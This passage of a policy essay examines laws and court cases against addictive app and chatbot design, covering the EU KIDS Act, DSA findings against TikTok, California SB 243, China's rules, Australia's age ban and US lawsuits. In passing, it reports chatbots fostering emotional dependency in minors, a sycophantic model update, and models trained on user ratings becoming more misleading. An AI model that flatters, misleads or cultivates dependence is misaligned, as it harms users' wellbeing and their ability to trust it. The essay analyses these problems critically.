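The Commission had proposed stricter rules for minors on September 17, in a KIDS Act that is also not yet law. The act would ban children under 13 from having social media accounts and give those aged 13 and 14 limited accounts accessed through a parent's account, according to LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, also reports a limit of one hour a day for 13- and 14-year-olds. The largest platforms would have to remove endless scrolling, reward tricks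 and notifications during sleeping hours for all minors. They would also have to submit new products to an independent auditor and show that they are safe, instead of leaving regulators to prove harm.

It covers chatbots explicitly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 applies to AI companions and to general chatbots that minors can use. Companies would have to:

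- avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- stop using a minor's earlier conversations in later ones by default, except where safety requires it;
- assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards, although small companies would be exempt from the monitoring;
- leave chatbots inside social networks, video platforms and games switched off until the minor activates them.

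Roeingh supports the shift from policing single answers to looking at a user's whole relationship with a chatbot, but doubts that companies can tell when attachment becomes dependency. A chatbot that comforts a lonely child and remembers the conversation the next day may be doing good, but over several months the same behavior may replace friends. Roeingh also notes that the article doesn't expressly cover training, where much of a model's agreeableness comes from.

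A company could test for dependency with a month-long trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues. But they studied adults, and it would be hard to justify assigning children to a chatbot that researchers expect to create dependence. A regulator might have to accept evidence from adults, or compare children who already use different products and adjust for other differences between the children.

The limit on memory is easier to enforce, since an inspector can check whether a chatbot recalls last week's conversation. It would also weaken one of the main reasons users stay with an assistant they would otherwise leave. But it would make an AI tutor less useful, because the tutor would have to ask every day what the student found difficult.

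### Rules and cases already under way

The European Commission is already acting under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act, objecting to its endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission made similar findings about autoplay and endless scrolling on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026).

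These cases go further than the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act. The law firm Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* interprets the February findings as a demand that TikTok redesign its main features for everyone instead of offering optional controls. If the Commission wins, adults on TikTok may get more protection from the older Digital Services Act than from the Digital Fairness Act. But the new law would also cover most smaller services, which the older one doesn't reach.

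On November 6 the Commission issued findings on TikTok's recommendations. Its investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing material that was legal and within TikTok's own rules. They concluded that the feed kept showing people more of what they had watched, even when it was about sadness or body image, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. That would reduce the error Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which a company mistakes impulsive viewing for enjoyment. All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them.

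California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision against unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage more use, so the law does little about engagement optimization. TikTok's one-hour prompt barely reduced teenagers' use, and a reminder every three hours will probably have even less effect.

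In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI that would bar companies from making it a design goal to replace human contact or induce dependence. The draft also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and extra checks on services with more than a million registered users. The regulator issued final rules in April 2026. A ban on a design goal is hard to enforce when a company can reach the same result by training on user ratings. The models in El and Zou's experiment became more misleading even though nobody had set that as a goal.

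In the United States, courts have acted faster than Congress. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used them since childhood. The sum is tiny for either company, but thousands of similar cases were pending. The plaintiff had sued over features such as autoplay, and so avoided the legal protection that platforms usually have for content posted by users. The threat of many such verdicts helps explain the $18 billion that Meta agreed to pay the states in August.

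The same argument can work against chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the maker of Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on whether the design was defective. A plaintiff must also prove an injury, which is much easier for a death or a hospital stay than for a gradual loss of skill or slightly weaker friendships.

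The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand information without waiting for an injury. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's maker and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The orders don't oblige the companies to change anything. They are useful mainly because they let the FTC learn what companies measure, which outsiders otherwise discover only from leaks and lawsuits.

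### What earlier limits achieved

China has the longest record of a limit that applies to all competing companies. From November 2019, it allowed minors to play online games for 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on holidays. In August 2021, it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and holidays.

In a 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* study, Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play recorded before and after the 2019 rule. They found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common. The average account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before. The records didn't include players' ages, so adults' play could have masked a decline among minors. The study also had no comparison country, and China's system for checking identities was still incomplete.

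The 2021 rule seems to have had more effect on recorded play. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 0.7% of the time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, down from 6.4% a year earlier. However, Tencent can count only the players it recognizes as minors, so a child who borrows a grandparent's account counts as an adult. The company also wanted to show the government that it was complying. Neither source shows what children did with the time, or whether they slept more or did better at school.

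Australia has required social media companies to keep out under-16s since December 10, 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January, companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is far more than the number of Australians aged 10 to 15, so a lot of children must have had several accounts or ones they no longer used. The regulator, eSafety, reported in March 2026 that about seven in ten surveyed parents whose children had accounts before the ban said their children still had accounts. LaCasse reports that in August eSafety identified relatively easy ways around the ban.

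If three in ten really lost their accounts, that is a larger change than any voluntary tool described so far has achieved. It may still be too small to free the rest from the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, since most of a teenager's friends would still have accounts. The effect on wellbeing is not yet known. eSafety is following more than 4,000 young people and their parents for at least two years, but the ban is national, so there is no group of Australian teenagers without it to compare them with. The ban also doesn't cover AI assistants, so teenagers may move some of their time to chatbots.

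Both countries restricted who could use a product and for how long, but didn't require changes to its design. Their results therefore provide little evidence about rules that do, such as a ban on autoplay or a limit on simulated affection. If those rules applied to adults too, they would be harder to evade, because a teenager using an adult's account would still get the safer version.

### The case against regulation

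Vague definitions may be the biggest problem for laws on AI assistants. For example, an assistant's follow-up question about someone's health might uncover an important symptom or just prolong the chat. If regulators punish anything that increases use, companies may remove features people value, but if they punish only features meant to be addictive, companies will say the features have a different purpose. The Kleinberg model suggests a better criterion, which is whether people are glad afterwards that they spent the extra time. A regulator would need surveys or experiments to apply it, and the answer may differ between users.

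Adults can also evade design rules. Anyone with a good enough computer can download an open-weight model, remove its restrictions and use it as a companion. Few people will make that effort, so a rule could still protect most of the public, though it could miss some of the people most attached to such companions.

Rules for minors require companies to find out which users are minors, which affects adults too. Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, warned that a store of ages, identity documents and family links would attract criminals. Companies have an interest in this argument, but BEUC's director, who wants stricter rules, also said that age checks raise serious privacy concerns. The risk is greater for assistants than for video apps, because people tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Rules that protect users of all ages don't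 require age checks, which is one reason European Digital Rights prefers them.

Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Auditing long-term outcomes could have a similar effect. The year-long trial described earlier would start with about 34,000 people and, at an assumed $50 each, would cost $1.7 million. That is negligible for OpenAI but more than a quarter of Kagi's estimated yearly revenue.

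Exempting small companies would solve this for a search engine like Kagi, but the exemption would also cover many companion apps, which can have few employees and very attached customers. It might be better for a regulator to run the trials itself and charge companies according to their revenue. LaCasse reports that the KIDS Act would make the largest platforms pay for their own supervision.

The objection that regulation is paternalistic is strongest for adults. Many participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues were content with their phone use, and a ban on streaks or autoplay would take something from people like them to help others. Turning these features off by default would take much less, because people who want them could turn them back on once. The objection is weaker for teenagers, and for products that people would pay to remove from everyone's life, because in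 those cases free choice isn't giving people what they want.

### Whether the threat is already working

Companies sometimes restrain themselves before a law applies to them, perhaps to avoid one. In 2017, two years before the national rule, Tencent limited children's time on its most popular game, days after a Communist Party newspaper had criticized it. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. Several families were suing it, the FTC had sent its orders the month before, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The loss to the company was limited, since by its own account minors were less than a tenth of its users.

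OpenAI's record is more mixed. It announced parental controls in September 2025, a week after it was sued by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. But it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users mocked it, and it introduced break reminders three weeks before the lawsuit. Its employees may have wanted these changes anyway, and a threat can help them win internal arguments.

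A clearer test is whether a company behaves differently where the threat applies. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos and inviting friends. Adults could exchange the points for gift cards. The European Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself two days later. That August it made a binding promise never to bring them back to the EU, but the promise didn't apply anywhere else. Meta's August 2026 settlement likewise limits teenagers' time only in the states and territories that signed it.

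If TikTok had ended the rewards mainly out of concern for users, it would have had the same reason to end them in other countries. Public ridicule and lost business can also make companies retreat, but only when users notice the problem or leave because of it. When users don't notice a harm and it doesn't reduce profits, the threat has to come from somewhere else, and it works only while companies believe that someone will carry it out.
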